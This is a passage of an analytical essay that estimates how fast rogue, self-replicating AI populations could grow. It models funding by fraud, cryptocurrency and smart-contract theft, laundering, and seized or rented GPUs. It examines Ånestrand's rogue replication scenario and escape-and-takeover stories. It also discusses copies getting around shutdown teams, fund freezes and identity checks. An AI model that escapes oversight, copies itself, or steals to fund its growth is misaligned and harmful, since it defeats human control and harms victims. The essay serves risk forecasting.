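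Even the growth in these totals is hard to interpret. TRM Labs, a rival firm, gives a similar total of $158 billion in *TRM's New Crypto Crime Report Shows Illicit Flows Hit a Record* and attributes the rise partly to new sanctions and better identification of addresses. Chainalysis also keeps revising its old figures upward as it identifies more addresses. Its total for 2023 rose from $24.2 billion to $46.1 billion within a year, according to *The 2025 Crypto Crime Report* (2025).

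Luca Righetti, a researcher at the AI policy organisation GovAI, compared several cybercrime estimates in an online comment. FBI complaints, multiplied by four to cover the world and by two for unreported crime, gave $50 billion to $100 billion a year. A British estimate of how many people fall for scams gave about $30 billion, and cryptocurrency payments gave $15 billion to $60 billion. An older survey of American computer crime gave about $540 billion. Righetti settled on $30 billion to $300 billion.

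Righetti put little trust in the figures above a trillion dollars. One had no published method. Another, of $1.5 trillion, included $800 billion from illegal online markets, much of which people wouldn't normally call cybercrime. It also included $150 billion a year from stolen data, assuming each stolen personal record was worth $200. By contrast, a UN estimate from 2010 put identity theft at $1 billion.

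*Global Cybercrime Damages*, a later GovAI report by Lukosiute, Halstead and Righetti (2026), examined 27 estimates of these damages, which ranged from tens of billions of dollars to tens of trillions. Its own estimate is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. Much of the uncertainty comes from not knowing what share of cybercrimes is reported. Scaling the FBI's 2024 figure for losses to the world economy gives $630 billion if 10 percent of cybercrimes are reported and $70 billion if 90 percent are.

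The highest figure in the comparison, $22.5 trillion, comes from a model by the think tank RAND. The model assumes that every company in an industry loses the same share of its revenue as companies in a database of unusually severe incidents. Cybercrime would then cost 22 percent of world output, which Lukosiute and colleagues consider unreasonable. They regard RAND's models as estimates of the damage attacks could do in theory.

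The same 1 percent share therefore pays for very different numbers of GPUs:

| Total used | Amount per year | 1% share | GPU-hours at $2 | GPUs running all year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fraud reported to the FBI in 2025 | $17.7 billion | $177 million | 88.5 million | 10,100 |
| Illicit cryptocurrency, without sanctioned entities | About $50 billion | $500 million | 250 million | 28,500 |
| Righetti's range | $30–300 billion | $300 million–3 billion | 150 million–1.5 billion | 17,100–171,000 |
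| Lukosiute and colleagues, central estimate | $500 billion | $5 billion | 2.5 billion | 285,000 |
| RAND's highest model | $22.5 trillion | $225 billion | 112.5 billion | 12.8 million |

Even without the RAND model, the largest result is 28 times the smallest.

### What criminals keep

Most of these totals measure what crime costs its victims, which is more than criminals earn from it. Lukosiute and colleagues' $500 billion estimate includes $100 billion spent on preventing attacks and $125 billion that businesses spend on repairs and other consequences of attacks. At most $275 billion could have reached criminals, so a 1 percent share would pay for about 157,000 GPUs instead of 285,000.

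The FBI's total is closer to what criminals take because it mostly leaves out costs such as lost business and repairs. Security Point Break (2026), a cybersecurity news site, reports that victims of ransomware, which locks up their data until they pay, claimed only $32.3 million in losses. The FBI thinks such claims are often too low because many victims didn't include those costs.

The money that leaves victims' accounts is revenue, and criminals keep only part of it. They pay staff and suppliers, launderers take a cut, and some of the money goes back to the victims. An AI would save on staff but would still pay for failed attempts.

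Income per worker is more useful than total income for estimating growth. Lukosiute and colleagues discuss one case where others have tried to estimate it, the scam centres of South-East Asia, where gangs hold people captive and force them to defraud strangers online. The United States Institute of Peace assumed that each worker brings in $350 a day, which gave a total of $63.9 billion a year. Lukosiute and colleagues could not find a source for the $350. They guess that scam workers bring in between $35 billion and $111 billion a year. With 370,000 to 500,000 workers, this is about $190 to $820 per worker per day.

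If a copy on one rented GPU brought in as much, the baseline equation would give a doubling time of five to nine days. This estimate is very generous, because the income figure is before the gangs' expenses and is an average for established organisations with people to handle the money. The figure also doesn't show how many more workers could earn as much before they ran out of victims.

### Why a share gives no growth rate

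The market-share method estimates how large a population could grow if it captured 1 percent of American fraud, but not how long that would take. Growing from one copy to that size, 10,100 copies, requires about 13.3 doublings. This would take 77 days in the fast rented case from the baseline calculation and about 21 months in the slow case.

Once the AI's share of total losses from fraud and theft stops rising, its income grows only as fast as those losses. If losses continued to rise by 26 percent a year, its income would double every three years.

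The result is a ceiling only for an AI that takes over existing crime, because an AI that found new victims could enlarge the market. Chainalysis reported that scams using AI were 4.5 times as profitable as traditional ones, according to PYMNTS's *Chainalysis Says AI Scams Drove Crypto Fraud up 17% in 2025*. The comparison doesn't show that AI caused the difference, since the most successful gangs may also be the most likely to use it, but it is a reason not to treat today's totals as a fixed limit.

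A 1 percent share would also be hard to notice. Lukosiute and colleagues conclude that the data are too poor to show directly whether AI has caused a modest increase in cybercrime, and $5 billion a year taken by an AI would be well within the margin of error.

### A simulated theft with both costs and income

Crime statistics rarely show what criminals spent. An exception is a study by Xiao, Killian and colleagues for Anthropic and the research programme MATS, published in December 2025. The researchers ran AI agents on smart contracts, which are programs on a blockchain that hold and transfer money automatically. They used simulated copies of 2,849 recently launched contracts with no known flaws, and because the copies were simulated, no real money was at risk.

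GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 both found two flaws that could have let a thief take $3,694 in total. Running GPT-5 on all the contracts cost $3,476, or $1.22 per contract. The profit would have been $218, or $109 per flaw.

This is a return of about 6.3 percent. An AI that reinvested everything at that rate would need more than 11 rounds of searching to double its money. If each round took two weeks, the doubling time would be about 160 days.

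Even that is too optimistic, because the AI would run out of contracts. The 2,849 were all the contracts on one blockchain that had launched within a six-month period and met the researchers' criteria, such as having at least $1,000 available to trade, so an AI with ten times as much money could not search ten times as many. If it found only $218 in profit every six months, it could rent an H100 for four and a half days of that time. Searching other blockchains would raise the limit but not remove it.

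The result also depended on timing. One of the flaws was worth about $2,500 on the day of the test but would have been worth nearly $19,000 at its peak in June. If the agent had found it then, the total income would have been almost six times the cost.

### Cheaper searches and competing thieves

Because the margin is so thin, cheaper inference makes a large difference. Xiao and colleagues found that the number of tokens Claude models needed per successful theft fell by about 70 percent over four generations, so the same budget would buy 3.4 times as many successful thefts as six months earlier.

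*CyberChainBench*, a newer benchmark from June 2026, suggests that the cheapest models can be good value. DeepSeek V4 cost $0.37 per case and scored 36.6 percent at exploiting flaws. Claude Opus 4.7 cost $4.45 per case and scored 42.3 percent, while Gemini 3.1 Pro cost $14.92 and scored only 20.2 percent. DeepSeek V4 made a simulated profit of $44.7 million, but this came from past attacks, and an AI can't steal money from a contract that someone else has already emptied.

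If an AI could search the 2,849 contracts at 37 cents each and find the same two flaws, the search would cost about $1,050 instead of $3,476, and each dollar spent would return about $3.50. If each round took two weeks, the doubling time would fall from 160 days to about 8 days for as long as there were new contracts to search.

A rogue AI may not be able to find the same flaws as cheaply. Most of the money spent in the Anthropic study went on contracts where the agent found nothing. Finding flaws was also the main bottleneck on another benchmark, EVMBench, according to its developers. *Re-Evaluating EVMBench* (2026) found that the models best at finding flaws were not always the best at exploiting them. More reasoning didn't always help. GPT-5.2 scored 37.5 percent on exploitation at its low reasoning setting and 29.2 percent at its highest.

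Cheaper inference also helps everyone else searching for flaws. Only the first thief to exploit a flaw profits from it, and other people soon found both of the flaws that the AI discovered in the Anthropic study. Someone recovered the money at risk from one flaw and returned it to its owners. A real attacker took about $1,000 through the other, four days after the AI had found it.

If several searchers were equally likely to be first, they would on average split the $3,694 equally. At the original cost of $3,476, two searchers would both lose money. At $1,050, three could still make a small profit, but four would all lose money. Developers can use the same models to find and fix flaws before launch, which would leave less for the searchers.

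The study's better-known growth figure comes from contracts that criminals had attacked after the models' training data ended. Simulated takings from these contracts doubled about every 1.3 months over a year, rising from $5,000 to $4.6 million. This measures how much better new models became at stealing, and doesn't include any growth from an AI population reinvesting its income. Xiao and colleagues expect the trend to level off eventually.

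Two contracts accounted for 92 percent of the final value. In the study, the amount taken from a contract depended mainly on how much money it held, so better models would not keep doubling their income once they could empty the richest contracts. At $2 per GPU-hour, even $4.6 million would rent only about 260 GPUs for a year.

### The Binance theft

Large thefts bring in far more money, but at irregular intervals. On or about 29 October 2026, hackers stole more than $6.3 billion from Binance, the world's biggest cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI blamed North Korea (Greig (2026), in *FBI blames N. Korea's TraderTraitor for Binance theft*). At $2 an hour, the money would nominally rent

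$6,300,000,000 / ($2 × 8,760 hours) ≈ 360,000 GPUs for a year

If a rogue AI with 1,000 copies, each on its own GPU, had stolen the money and could spend it all at once, its population would grow 360-fold, or about 8.5 doublings. The average doubling time would be under three hours if the new copies all started within a day, or 43 days if averaged over the year the money would last. Neither figure can be used to predict later growth, because the population would have grown in a single jump.

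After the jump, running 360,000 copies would cost $17.3 million a day. To stay at that size through theft alone, the AI would have to steal another $6.3 billion the next year, almost twice the total from all cryptocurrency thefts in 2025. If it failed, it would have to shut down most of its copies when the money ran out, unless they had started earning enough in other ways to cover their running costs.

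North Korea's record shows how uneven income from theft is, even for experienced thieves. Its suspected hacks have caused more than $13 billion in losses since 2021, nearly half of it from the Binance theft. Garcia (2025) reports in *North Korea stole a record amount of crypto—again* that North Korea took about 59 percent of the cryptocurrency stolen worldwide in 2025, or roughly $2 billion. A single theft, from the exchange Bybit, brought in $1.4 billion of that. A growth rate estimated from income in the month of a big theft would therefore be very different from one estimated a month later.

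### The difficulty of spending stolen money

The figure of 360,000 GPUs also assumes that a thief can spend all the stolen money. By 22 November, $2.85 billion of the Binance money was frozen and another $2.35 billion was still in wallets linked to the attack, according to Radar Digital's *Binance hack* (2026). That leaves about $1.1 billion, less than a fifth of the total and enough to rent about 63,000 GPUs for a year. The thieves might still use the $2.35 billion, but they might lose some of the $1.1 billion.

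Frozen funds count as an ordinary obstacle in an estimate of unhindered growth, because banks and exchanges freeze stolen money whether or not they suspect an AI.

Smaller frauds attract less attention. An FBI team that tries to stop fraudulent transfers froze $679 million, or 58 percent, of the $1.16 billion at stake in its 2025 cases (Security Point Break). But the frozen money equaled only about 3 percent of the losses victims reported to the FBI that year, so most fraudsters seem to avoid having their transfers frozen, at least where losses are reported.

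When the police do act, the effect on growth depends on how far the thief's takings exceed its costs. If a copy took $480 a day but lost 58 percent of it, the doubling time in the baseline calculation would rise from 5.8 days to about 9. At that loss rate, a copy would have to take at least $114 a day to cover its daily rent of $48.

Laundering also reduces the proceeds. Greig quotes a researcher who says that the North Korean group quickly passes stolen funds to Chinese launderers for a lump sum or a percentage. The launderers then bear the risk that someone freezes the money. With a similar arrangement, a rogue AI would be paid sooner but earn a lower margin, and it would depend on people who could keep the money for themselves.

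The market for this service is large. Bloomberg Government's *Chinese Money Laundering Groups Drive Crypto Crime* (2026) reports that launderers handled more than $82 billion in illicit cryptocurrency in 2025, including $16.1 billion handled by Chinese-language networks. An AI that stole a few million dollars a year would be a tiny customer, but the Binance theft alone equals almost 40 percent of what those networks processed that year.

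A much smaller theft could still matter for growth. At November prices, an AI that stole $1 million and could spend it could run the 160-GPU model discussed earlier for 88 days, enough to cover a two-week income delay six times over.

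## A published scenario: from 100,000 copies to a million

Rogue AIs could use seized machines, paid work and theft together to run more copies of themselves, but few forecasts put dates and totals on the result. Alvin Ånestrand's *AI 2027 - Rogue Replication Timeline* (2025) gives both. It is an alternative version of AI 2027, a scenario in which a fictional American company, OpenBrain, builds increasingly capable models named Agent-1, Agent-2 and so on. Ånestrand's version departs from the original in mid-2026, when AIs begin copying themselves across cloud computers outside anyone's control.

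### The path to a million

In the story, a company develops the first AI capable of this in early 2026. The first wave comes about six months later, after someone releases a capable enough model as open source. Some people run it with too few safeguards, and others launch copies on purpose, usually with some cryptocurrency to get them started. Most of the copies have instructions to make money, and they spend most of their income on more computing power.

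By November 2026 there are about 100,000 copies. Ånestrand divides them by what they are trying to do:

- 70 percent earn money, legally or illegally.
- 20 percent engage in cyberwarfare, and began with money or computers from a government.
- 7 percent have miscellaneous goals, such as helping people or spreading a message.
- 3 percent are deliberately destructive.

Ånestrand argues that the money-makers dominate because their human sponsors give them more to start with, and because an AI that pursues only income multiplies more efficiently than one that also pursues other goals.

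In February 2027, China steals Agent-2, and the US government responds by letting its own copies of the model operate autonomously. Some of these copies rent computers from a cloud provider, where someone notices what they are, extracts the weights and sells access to them. Within a month, anyone with enough computing power can run Agent-2, and it soon replaces most of the older copies. By April there are about a million copies.

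In November, the population has not yet reached "saturation", Ånestrand's term for the point at which bottlenecks make further growth difficult. The LessWrong version of the scenario contains the first half of the story and the counts. The calculation behind the counts is in a separate analysis, the "Rogue AI Count Forecast", which accompanies the full version on Ånestrand's blog. In a comment on LessWrong, Ånestrand gives a rough estimate that copies of Agent-2 would need so much computing power that the population could reach "a few million instances at most".

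### The implied doubling time

Growing from 100,000 copies to a million takes log₂(10), or about 3.3, doublings. If that happens in five months, or 150 days, the doubling time is

150 / 3.3 ≈ 45 days

or six to seven weeks. The scenario gives months rather than exact dates, so the interval could be anything from four months to six, which would put the doubling time between 37 and 54 days. Rounding matters even more. If the true increase were fivefold, the population would double every 65 days, and if it were twentyfold, every 35.

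A doubling time of 45 days is close to the 48 days of the slow rented case in the baseline calculation, where a copy earns $60 a day and costs $48. With the same start-up cost and income delay, the scenario's growth would require an average margin of about $13 per copy per day. If only the money-making 70 percent earned anything, each would have to bring in about $87 a day to support the rest and pay for this growth, which is far less than the $480 a day of the fast case. Ånestrand has the other groups earn some money too, so the actual requirement would be lower.

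At $2 per GPU-hour, running a million copies on one H100 each would cost $17.5 billion a year, about as much as all the fraud losses reported to the FBI in 2025. If the copies shared clusters as efficiently as copies of the 10-trillion-parameter model discussed earlier, they would need about 530,000 H100s, which would cost $9.3 billion a year.

Computing power could also grow faster than the number of copies. Agent-2 is larger than many of the models it replaces. If each new copy needed twice as many chips as an old one, the copies' total computing power would rise twentyfold between November and April, doubling every 35 days.

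### The first few months

The scenario implies faster growth in its first few months, but how much faster depends on a number it doesn't give, which is how many copies people launch at the start. From the beginning of July to the middle of November is about 135 days. The average doubling time needed to reach 100,000 copies in that period would be:

| Copies launched at the start | Doublings needed | Average doubling time |
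|---|---|---|
| 1 | 16.6 | 8 days |
| 100 | 10 | 14 days |
| 1,000 | 6.6 | 20 days |
| 10,000 | 3.3 | 41 days |
| 50,000 | 1 | 135 days |

If the population started from a single copy, it would have to double more than five times as fast before November as afterwards. If people launched 12,500 copies in the first days, growth would not slow in November, since three doublings of 45 days each would produce 100,000.

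People would probably keep launching copies rather than start them all at once. Suppose the population doubled every 45 days on its own and people added 220 new copies a day. It would again reach 100,000 after 135 days, and people would have launched about 30,000 of those copies directly. But if people launched 740 copies a day, the total would be the same even if no copy ever made another. So you can't tell from a count of the population whether an AI is sustaining itself or is just a popular program that many people install.

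Starting funds make this even harder. If a sponsor gives one copy $6,720, that pays for ten copies for two weeks at the baseline price. The AI could start all ten on its first day, which would be 3.3 doublings before any copy had earned a dollar, as many as from November to April. If no copy ever earned anything, all ten would stop two weeks later.

Something like this has happened on a small scale. On 31 July 2026, Toby Ord received an email from an AI agent on a platform called iLands, where each agent has a balance of tokens that it uses up as it runs. The agent had 5,163 tokens left, was using about 168 a day and had earned none. It expected to last another 31 days, although its subject line gave 49. It also wrote that several hundred other agents were in the same position. Someone counting agents in the platform's first weeks might have seen rapid growth, but none of it would have come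 from the agents' earnings.

### Why 45 days is not an unhindered estimate

In Ånestrand's scenario, governments set up teams to find and shut down rogue AIs, starting with the most harmful, and begin building systems to monitor computing power. By early 2027, many countries have made it a crime to pay a rogue AI or help it, and cloud providers must check their customers' identities thoroughly. Providers make a lot of money from rogue AIs, so they oppose the checks, which many copies get around.

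Copies must therefore multiply faster than the total grows, to replace the ones that are lost. If authorities shut down 1 percent of copies a day, or about a quarter of them each month, a population that doubled every 45 days despite the shutdowns would double every 27 days without them. The forum version of the scenario gives no shutdown rate, so the 1 percent is an illustration.

Outside money has the opposite effect on the estimate. The share of copies used for cyberwarfare rises from 20 to 25 percent in early 2027. If it stays at 25 percent until April, the number of cyberwarfare copies grows from 20,000 to 250,000, about a quarter of the whole increase. These copies do some work to fund themselves, but they exist because governments want them. If outside money paid for a quarter of the population's growth, the copies' own earnings would have doubled the population only every 60 days.

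The 45 days result from reinvestment, sponsorship and police work together, and the published totals don't show how much each contributed. If Ånestrand's copies had only their own income and nobody shut them down, they could therefore multiply much faster or much more slowly than in the story.

The expected ceiling complicates the figure further. If "a few million" means three million and growth slows steadily as the population approaches that limit, growing from 100,000 to a million in 150 days would require the population to double every 40 days at the start and every 58 days by the end. Even without slowing, the population would reach three million after another 71 days, in the summer of 2027, so it could double fewer than two more times before reaching the ceiling. Extending the scenario's growth to a full year would give a population of 28 million, which is well above what Ånestrand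 expects.

Hardware could limit the population much earlier. At the cluster's ratio of chips to copies, even 100,000 copies of a very large model would need about 53,000 H100s, far more than a small renter could find in 2026.

### The wave that did not come

Before writing any scenarios, Ånestrand described a plan in *Musings on Scenario Forecasting and AI* to write one or two, wait a few months, see what came true and adjust the method. By December 2026, the 2026 part of the timeline can be checked this way.

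Nobody has publicly identified a first wave, let alone 100,000 copies. In June, when the wave was due, Mogensen (2026) reported in *Scientists just built a powerful AI computer worm* on a research prototype that used AI to learn as it spread. In October, Hetzscholdt (2026) still described fully independent replication as unproven in *AI models are approaching the ability to replicate autonomously*. At the end of that month, Bonifacic (2026) wrote in *What happens when AI starts self-replicating?* that Anthropic was warning that self-replicating AI would come soon.

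*Rogue AI agent engages 'Skynet mode' to search the internet* (Fadilpašić, 2026) describes what may be the closest real event to this scenario. A malicious agent was finding other people's poorly protected AI models and using them to mine cryptocurrency. Like most of Ånestrand's copies, it was trying to make money. But taking over models that are already running is closer to seizing computers than to paying for them, and this was a single operation, far smaller than a population of 100,000.

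The missing wave is clear evidence against the scenario's start date but much weaker evidence about its growth rate, because nobody can measure the growth of a population that hasn't started. It does make some combinations of start date and growth rate unlikely. A single copy that started at the beginning of July and multiplied as fast as the first row of the table requires would have had more than 600,000 descendants by 5 December, and people would almost certainly have noticed them. If the population had instead doubled every 45 days, there would now be about 11 copies, and quite possibly nobody would have noticed.

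The growth rate also depends on why the wave is late. Anthropic's October tests included an open-weight model that could complete the whole copying cycle, at least on devices without a login, so the ability to copy seems to have arrived not long after Ånestrand expected it. Models may still be unable to reliably earn more than they cost. In that case, the growth rate for a self-funding population is currently zero or negative, and the first population to sustain itself would probably start just above break-even and grow slowly. Or a model might already be able to earn enough, but few people have tried to launch one, perhaps because they fear the consequences. Models would then keep improving in the meantime, and a population that started in 2027 or 2028 might earn well above its costs from the beginning and grow faster than the one in the scenario.

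The evidence on freelance work and small businesses favours the first explanation for most agents, though Fable 5.2's score on the Remote Labor Index suggests that the best models may already be past break-even on some kinds of work. Because those models are not open-weight, Ånestrand expects rogue AIs to be a few months behind them. That lag could matter when scores are doubling every three months.

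Forecasts of when AI will reach a given ability often move by more than the whole period the scenario covers. Early in 2026, the AI Futures Project, the group behind AI 2027, reported that Daniel Kokotajlo, one of its forecasters, had moved one of his median dates from late 2029 to mid-2028. The forecast was for when a leading AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI to write software. A change of that size would move Ånestrand's first wave by more than a year, but the time taken to grow from 100,000 copies to a million could stay the same.

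### Stories in which growth takes days

Ånestrand compared four other stories about escaped AIs while preparing the timeline, and two of them move far faster than it does. In *Scale Was All We Needed, At First*, Google DeepMind's best model escapes and makes demands of the US president within days. In *It Looks Like You're Trying to Take Over the World*, an AI called Clippy takes over a billion devices through one software flaw and kills off humanity within a month of its arrival.

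Growing from one device to a billion takes 30 doublings, so Clippy's population must double at least once a day on average. The Mirai botnet grew even faster until it ran short of vulnerable devices, so seizing machines at that speed is not absurd in itself. The story removes that limit by assuming that the same flaw works on a billion devices, and it also assumes that those devices have enough computing power to be useful. A billion of the cheap television boxes in Anthropic's experiments would have only about as much computing power as 20,000 H100s.

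Clippy then uses its machines to train a much more capable successor. Ånestrand's rogue AIs of 2026 can do little more than fine-tune themselves and improve the software around the model, and they hack about as well as human professionals. Unlike Clippy, which can take what it needs, they have to pay for most of their growth.

An AI can take over quickly without its number of copies growing quickly. In *How AI Might Take Over in 2 Years*, an AI called U3 escapes unnoticed but continues to improve mainly on its developer's computers, which the developer pays for. Its escaped copies therefore never have to earn enough to pay for as much computing power themselves.

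The fourth story, *AI and Leviathan*, is closest to Ånestrand's. Several weak AIs leak onto the internet and infect computers, and governments and companies respond by restricting access to networks and online services. The AIs do damage, but they are only one of many causes of upheaval. Shortages of data and computing power delay superintelligence.

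## Which assumptions change the answer

Doubling times range from about two hours to more than a year across the routes, and the evidence for them also varies widely. In the table, "none" means the route avoids a cost or needs no income, and "gap" means no one has supplied a figure.

| Case | What doubles | Start-up cost | Margin | Income delay | Doubling time | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
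| Seized GPU servers | Copies | None | None needed | None | 2 hours, or 10 in the stricter test | Calculation from laboratory measurements |
| Seized office network | Copies | None | None needed | None | 38 hours on average | Laboratory measurement |
| Seized household devices | Copies | None | None needed | None | 1.3 to 4 days | Calculation |
| Mirai botnet (no AI) | Devices | None | None needed | None | 75 minutes at first | Measurement on the real internet |
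| Rented GPU, low pay | Copies | $672 | $12 a day | 14 days | 48 days | Calculation with illustrative inputs |
| Rented GPU, high pay | Copies | $672 | $432 a day | 14 days | 5.8 days | Calculation with illustrative inputs |
| Bought GPU | Copies | $30,000 | $52 to $472 a day | 14 days | 53 to 409 days | Calculation with illustrative inputs |
| Freelance work by Fable 5.2 | Money | $150 per attempt | $111 per attempt | 14 days | 17 days | Calculation from a measured success rate |
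| Theft from smart contracts | Money | $3,476 per search | $218 per search | 14 days | 160 days | Calculation from a simulation |
| One percent of US fraud | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Gap | Only a final size |
| Ånestrand's scenario | Copies | Gap | Gap | Gap | 45 days | Imagined |

Nobody has measured both an AI's income and its growth in the same case. The measured growth rates all come from hijacked machines, and the fastest is that of Mirai, a program with no AI in it. Every growth rate that depends on earning money has at least one assumed input, usually how long clients take to pay.

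Even measured inputs, such as the success rate, vary from test to test. In *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate*, Qwen3.5-122B succeeded in 19 percent of attempts on the first server, 9 percent on the second and 6 percent on the third. At 54 minutes per attempt, those rates would give doubling times of three and a half hours, seven hours and almost eleven hours. Each server had a different weakness, so the later ones may have been harder to hack.

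The office network shows how far an average can be from steady doubling. According to *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026), the copies there reached as many as seven generations in a week. If every copy had made one more in each generation, there would have been 128 copies, nearly four times the number of machines in the network. There were about 21 copies, so most must have had few descendants or none.

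### Varying one assumption at a time

In a middling case, a copy of the AI rents an H100 for $2 an hour and earns $5 an hour around the clock, leaving a margin of $3 an hour, or $72 a day. With the baseline's start-up cost of two weeks' rent and a 14-day income delay, the population doubles every 13 days. The next table shows the effect of changing one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Values | Doubling time |
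|---|---|---|
| Margin per GPU-hour | $0.10 / $0.50 / $18 / $198 | 204 / 48 / 5.8 / 2.9 days |
| Source of the GPU | Seized / rented / bought | 2 hours to 17 days / 13 days / 195 days |
| Income delay | 1 / 14 / 60 days | 1 / 13 / 57 days |
| Share of a 160-GPU cluster in paid use | 100 / 60 / 45 / 40 percent | 13 days / 28 days / 87 days / never |
| Share of the margin reinvested | 100 / 50 / 10 percent | 13 / 21 / 74 days |

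As in the baseline cases, the **margin** matters most when it is small. Forecasters need to know it to within a few cents when it is below about $1 an hour, but a rough estimate is enough above $20.

Higher chip rent also slows doubling. With pay at $5 an hour, the doubling time rises from 13 days at a rent of $2 an hour to 22 days at $2.95 and 31 days at $3.50. The choice of model can matter more than either. Palisade's smaller Qwen model ran on a single A100, an older chip that Palisade priced at $1 to $2 an hour, while the larger one needed two H100s at $5 to $8 an hour for the pair. If both models earned $5 an hour, a population of the smaller one could double in as little as 8 days, while the larger one would at best break even.

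The figures from 80,000 Hours imply that a chip could bring in $10 to $100 for every dollar it costs to run, but Anthropic's return is much lower. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026) puts the company's revenue for the first half of 2026 at $16.286 billion, or $1.82 per dollar spent on computing. A rogue AI with that return would earn $3.64 an hour from a chip that costs $2 an hour to run, and its computing power would double every 19 days.

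Anthropic's computing bill presumably includes training new models, so its return on inference alone should be higher. But Anthropic sells some of the best models to customers who trust it, so a rogue AI running an open-weight model would probably earn less per chip. A return of ten to one seems like what an AI might get from a few unusually good jobs.

**Seized, rented or bought.** In this example, the population grows about one-fifteenth as fast if the AI buys GPUs instead of renting them. Seizing GPUs is usually faster than renting them, but if the AI had to search for a week to find each server, its population would double every 17 days, which is slower than if it rented.

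A population large enough to buy up existing supplies would also have to wait for new factories, like the buyers in Binder's robot example. Forethought's *The Industrial Explosion* (2025) explains part of the slowdown. If a factory normally pays for itself over ten years and the owner wants to double output in one, each year's production must cover ten times as much of the factory's cost. Partly for this reason, Forethought raises its estimate of the doubling time for robots from five months to between one and two years, before allowing for savings on human planning and design. As a cross-check, US manufacturing produces goods worth about half its physical capital each year, which naively gives a doubling time of two years. Chip factories are among the most expensive factories, so the same correction should apply to GPUs.

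**Income delay.** Earlier, the baseline kept the start-up cost fixed at $672 while the delay changed. In practice, a copy that waits longer for its first income also needs more rent to survive the wait. If that rent is the whole start-up cost, then K = cL, and the delay cancels out of the quantity that determines x in the growth equation:

(r − c)L / K = (r − c)L / (cL) = (r − c)/c

The doubling time is then a fixed multiple of the delay. At $5 an hour, the multiple is 0.95, so clients who took 60 days to pay would raise the doubling time to 57 days. The same delay would raise the low-pay case in the first table from 48 days to 204, and the high-pay case from 5.8 days to 25. For a renter, slow payment is as serious as a thin margin. It matters much less for a buyer, whose doubling time depends mostly on the price of the chip. A 60-day delay would raise a buyer's doubling time only from 195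 days to 224.

**Minimum cluster size.** Once a 160-GPU cluster is running, its size affects the doubling time only if some of its time goes unsold. At $5 per GPU-hour, a fully busy cluster earns $800 an hour against rent of $320, so it breaks even with 40 percent of its time sold. With 60 percent sold, the population doubles in 28 days instead of 13. A population with many clusters could avoid this slowdown by closing the idle ones.

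**Reinvestment.** Reinvesting only half the margin delays doubling by about a week in the middle case. Erdil and Besiroglu find that saving less has a larger effect in a whole economy. In their model, output grows by 30 percent a year only if an AI worker costs less than $150,000 times the saving rate to the power 10/7. At their rough estimate of $15,000 per worker, the economy has to save about 20 percent of its output. If it saves half as much, a worker has to cost 63 percent less for the same growth.

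The profit margin and how the AI gets its GPUs can each lengthen the doubling time from weeks to most of a year. The delay before income arrives matters nearly as much if the AI rents its GPUs. The share of income it reinvests matters much less, unless it gives most of that income away. All of this holds only while each new copy of the AI earns as much as the first.

### When each new copy earns less

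Suppose that the population's total income after running costs grows more slowly than the number of copies. Call the first copy's margin m and let N copies together make

m × N^a dollars a day, with a below 1

If a is 0.5, for example, four times as many copies make only twice as much money. At K dollars per new copy, and leaving out the income delay, the population adds m × N^a / K copies a day. Dividing by N gives the growth rate per copy:

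g = (m/K) × N^(a−1)

The doubling time is ln 2 divided by g, so

doubling time = (K ln 2/m) × N^(1−a)

The first factor is the doubling time of a single copy, and the second grows with the population. With a = 0.5, a population that is 100 times larger takes 10 times as long to double (100^0.5 = 10). With a = 0.7, it takes about 4 times as long (100^0.3 ≈ 4).

The effect on a forecast is very large. The next table shows a year of growth, starting with one copy and a doubling time of 10 days.

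| a | Copies after one year | Doubling time by then |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (no falling returns) | 97 billion | 10 days |
| 0.9 | 300,000 | 35 days |
| 0.7 | 1,300 | 86 days |
| 0.5 | 190 | 136 days |

Growth in the first few days is almost the same in all four rows. Someone who extrapolated the initial 10-day doubling time would predict 97 billion copies, which is more than 300,000 times too many even if returns fall as gently as in the second row. When returns fall, the doubling time keeps rising, by about a fifth of a day every day if a is 0.7.

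This version is generous, because it lets running costs fall along with income. Rent does not work that way. If gross income follows the power law and every copy still costs c dollars a day, growth stops when the average copy earns only its rent, at

N = (r/c)^(1/(1−a))

where r is the first copy's income. If the first copy earns ten times its rent and a is 0.7, the population stops at about 2,150 copies. With a = 0.9, it could reach 10 billion. An AI that starts at 2.5 times its rent, as in the middling case, stops at 21 copies with a = 0.7 and about 9,500 with a = 0.9.

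There is little evidence on the value of a. Erdil and Besiroglu use 0.7 for the effect of labour on output when nothing else grows. In the vending-machine experiment, three agents sharing a location each earned 22 percent less, which gives a value of about 0.77. But this was one small trial, and the agents were competing for the same passers-by.

The power law also probably does not hold from the first copy. Ten extra sellers on a freelance site with hundreds of thousands would not move the price, so a would start close to 1 and drop once the copies had taken most of the work they were good at. Early growth is therefore an even worse guide to later growth, since the doubling time could stay at 10 days for months and then lengthen quickly.

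Some effects would instead raise *a*. 80,000 Hours argues that doubling an AI company's computing power should more than double its revenue, because the company can also use the extra computing power to train better models. A rogue AI that could improve itself might keep *a* near or above 1 for a while.

### How fast AI companies and chip production grow

AI companies are the nearest real example of computing power that earns money to buy more computing power, and Anthropic is the most striking case. InterCapital's research for investors gives Anthropic's annualised revenue at several dates, and Ehsan (2026), in *Anthropic Says Its Revenue Run Rate Jumped*, adds the latest figure from the company's stock-market filing.

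| Period | Annualised revenue | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| January to December 2024 | $87 million to $1 billion | 3.4 months |
| 2025 | $1 billion to $9 billion | 3.8 months |
| January to late May 2026 | $9 billion to $47 billion | 2 months |
| Late May to October 2026 | $47 billion to $81 billion | 6.5 months |

One busy month can raise annualised revenue a lot, because Anthropic calculates it by multiplying the past 28 days of usage fees by 13 and adding a year of subscriptions at the current monthly rate. Quarterly revenue under normal accounting rules rose 47 percent between the second and third quarters, a doubling time of 5.4 months. According to Ehsan, the filing warns that growth in the annualised figure will slow, possibly sharply.

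These figures don't fit a simple law of falling returns. If *a* had stayed at 0.7, the 540-fold rise from $87 million to $47 billion should have made growth about 15 times slower. Instead, growth was fastest just before the $47 billion mark. Better models kept making new kinds of paid work possible, and investors supplied money well ahead of profits. The law applies to copies of fixed ability, so a company that releases a new model every few months can grow faster than the law implies, but a rogue AI stuck with its original weights could not.

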